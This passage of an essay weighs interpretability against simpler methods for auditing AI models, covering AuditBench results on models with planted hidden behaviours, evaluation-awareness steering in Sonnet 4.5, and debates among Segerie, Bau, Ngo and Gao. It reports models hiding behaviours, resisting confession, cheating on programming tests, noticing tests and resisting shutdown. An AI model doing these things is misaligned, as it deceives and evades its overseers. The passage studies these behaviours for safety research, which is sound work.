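Access to internals therefore helped with the easiest models and slightly hurt with the others. These averages combine tools with very different results. Activation oracles and steering towards confession helped most, while steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. With only 14 behaviours, a difference of three or four points could reflect which behaviours the researchers happened to choose.

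The three best tools did not use the model's internals. One had the model continue raw text with no chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the third was prefilling (51.6%). They were this effective only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them, and did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

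Two of the behaviours show where tools that used the models' internals helped and where they didn't. One group of models was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI. When the model had been trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. The autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the tools that used no internals reached 15. For the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that used internals helped. Having the model write user messages did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

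The investigator, Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good clues from the tools. A model that cheated on programming tests had active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those faults. The results therefore reflect both how well Haiku 4.5 uses each tool and how much information the tool provides. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same features.

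The benchmark may also overstate how well some methods work. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural flaws. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The tools that don't use internals therefore lead mostly on the easier models. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles a future system with a real hidden aim, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

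### Segerie's objection

In 2023, before any of these comparisons, Segerie claimed that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He thought this was especially true of detecting deception. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting. He said other approaches deserved more attention, such as checking whether a model's answers are consistent, monitoring its chain of thought, and deliberately building small deceptive models to study.

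He also complained that interpretability researchers tend to pursue many aims with one project, when they would make more progress by working on each aim directly. He added that they usually explain a phenomenon after somebody else has found it, as happened with grokking.

Comparing interpretability methods with baselines is the natural test of his main claim, and the results mostly support it. Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, tools that don't use model internals performed best in AuditBench, and researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by changing its instructions. Orgad and colleagues now include beating prompting and fine-tuning among their criteria for a successful interpretability method, conceding that researchers can't assume such an advantage.

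The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest exception. Google DeepMind's team can't think of a method it would expect to suppress evaluation awareness better than steering. Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the simple ways to make its tests more realistic. Segerie might not accept the example, because he doubted that steering vectors count as interpretability. The DeepMind team partly agrees, since it classifies this work as using internals for control instead of understanding. But steering requires access to the model's internals, and prompting wasn't an obvious substitute.

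One exception doesn't refute a claim about most goals, but it suggests that simply counting wins and losses could mislead people about safety. A few cases in which a model detects that it is being tested may matter more than hundreds in which it follows instructions.

The team accepts much of Segerie's argument in its new strategy. It now includes chain-of-thought reading and prefilling among its methods, and has been pleasantly surprised by how well they work. The team still prefers problems where it expects studying a model's internals to help, but says researchers should try simpler methods even then, because that expectation may be wrong.

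### Tools and the ideas behind them

LoReFT ranks second in steering on AxBench, ahead of SAE features. Orgad and colleagues report that findings from interpretability inspired representation fine-tuning, the family of methods to which LoReFT belongs. AxBench counts LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, which makes its result look like a defeat for interpretability. The benchmark correctly shows that LoReFT steers better than an SAE feature, but it doesn't measure what earlier interpretability research contributed to LoReFT.

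Any comparison of finished tools leaves out ideas that have not yet led to one. An idea may take years to lead to a tool, and by then people may no longer call the tool interpretability. Potts, who also worked on AxBench, gives the example of register tokens, whose discovery led to better image-recognition transformers. A ranking of interpretability methods at the time by how well they controlled a model would not have included that discovery.

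Researchers can test an idea earlier by checking its predictions. For instance, the persona explanation of emergent misalignment implies that training a model on good advice about one subject should help repair a fault it learned from another, as it did in OpenAI's study. Such a prediction is most informative if people without the explanation would have expected something else. A successful prediction shows that the idea is at least partly right, but not that it will be important.

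### Curiosity and planning

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand usefulness. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), adapted from a workshop talk, replies to the DeepMind team with a story about glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which Bau regards as practical science at its best. In 1609 Galileo ground his own lenses and built a telescope that magnified twenty times. The Venetian senators saw that it could reveal distant ships hours early, and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky and found moons around Jupiter.

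Bau believes AI offers a similar opportunity. People used to have only one clear example of rational thought, their own, but now they can take a second one apart and examine every step. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle. He had long been concerned with whether the Earth moves around the Sun, and hoped the telescope would help settle the question. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The corrected story supports curiosity about a question that people already had reason to think important, which is close to what the DeepMind team recommends. It is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how many curious people found nothing.

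The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized the team's essay more directly in a comment. He argued that reasoning about expected impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of those theories. He also worried that much of AI safety research had settled for small improvements and no longer aimed to solve the problem. He later clarified that this second criticism was mainly about other work, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled.

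One commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people, so it isn't a safe guide on its own. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, but that the field put this aside when it began to optimise measurable performance. He admitted that it is easy to find support for such a theory in hindsight.

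### Gao's case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao compares today's methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each experiment yields a little information and may mislead, whereas a debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

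He agrees that research needs feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use the explanation alone to simulate when the feature is active, then put those activations into the model. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. To test a circuit, meaning the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, they can switch off everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains.

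By the strictest of these measures, every existing technique scores zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao still sees progress. In 2022, an explanation of how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team does this in new models trained to be easy to understand, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

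These measures test whether an explanation is accurate, not whether anyone can use it. Gao's tests are more demanding than reconstruction error, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations from features that nobody can explain. But they could have the same problem the DeepMind team found in its year of work on sparse autoencoders, when a score improved and nobody knew how much the improvement mattered. A researcher whose explanation of a small model passed the tests would still not know whether the same understanding would help to catch a deceptive large model.

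One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. A model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Partial explanations are also unreliable, because some parts of a network compensate when researchers remove others. The commenter still wanted this work to continue, since it might produce new methods and apply to very different systems. Another commenter argued that simpler methods can ultimately achieve less, because using a signal from a model's internals puts pressure on the model to hide it, while deeper understanding might help developers repair the underlying fault.

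### How much exploration to allow

The DeepMind team accepts that undirected basic science may produce the most important discoveries and thinks some researchers should pursue it, though it says its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument is about what the next person to join the field should work on. Many researchers choose basic science because they enjoy it, so the team expects there to be too much of it relative to its value.

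For exploratory projects, the team suggests studying realistic models and setting a time limit, often about two weeks. When the time is up, researchers look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference, even one they hadn't thought of before. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once. The team describes the limit as a point for deciding whether to continue, and would allow longer for work such as designing new architectures. Still, the rule would probably end some projects whose value takes years to appear, the kind Ngo and Bau want to protect.

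The team's favourite example also doesn't fully follow the team's own rules. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, told the team that objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but don't help him much during the research. His group usually starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many techniques until it understands what is happening. The team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful and thinks its strengths justify looser rules, but doesn't expect most researchers to have those strengths.

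Both sides want a mixture of the two kinds of work, so much of the disagreement is about proportions. Nobody in the debate gives a count of the researchers doing each kind. The DeepMind team has the impression that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to tell whether too many are working on full reverse-engineering.
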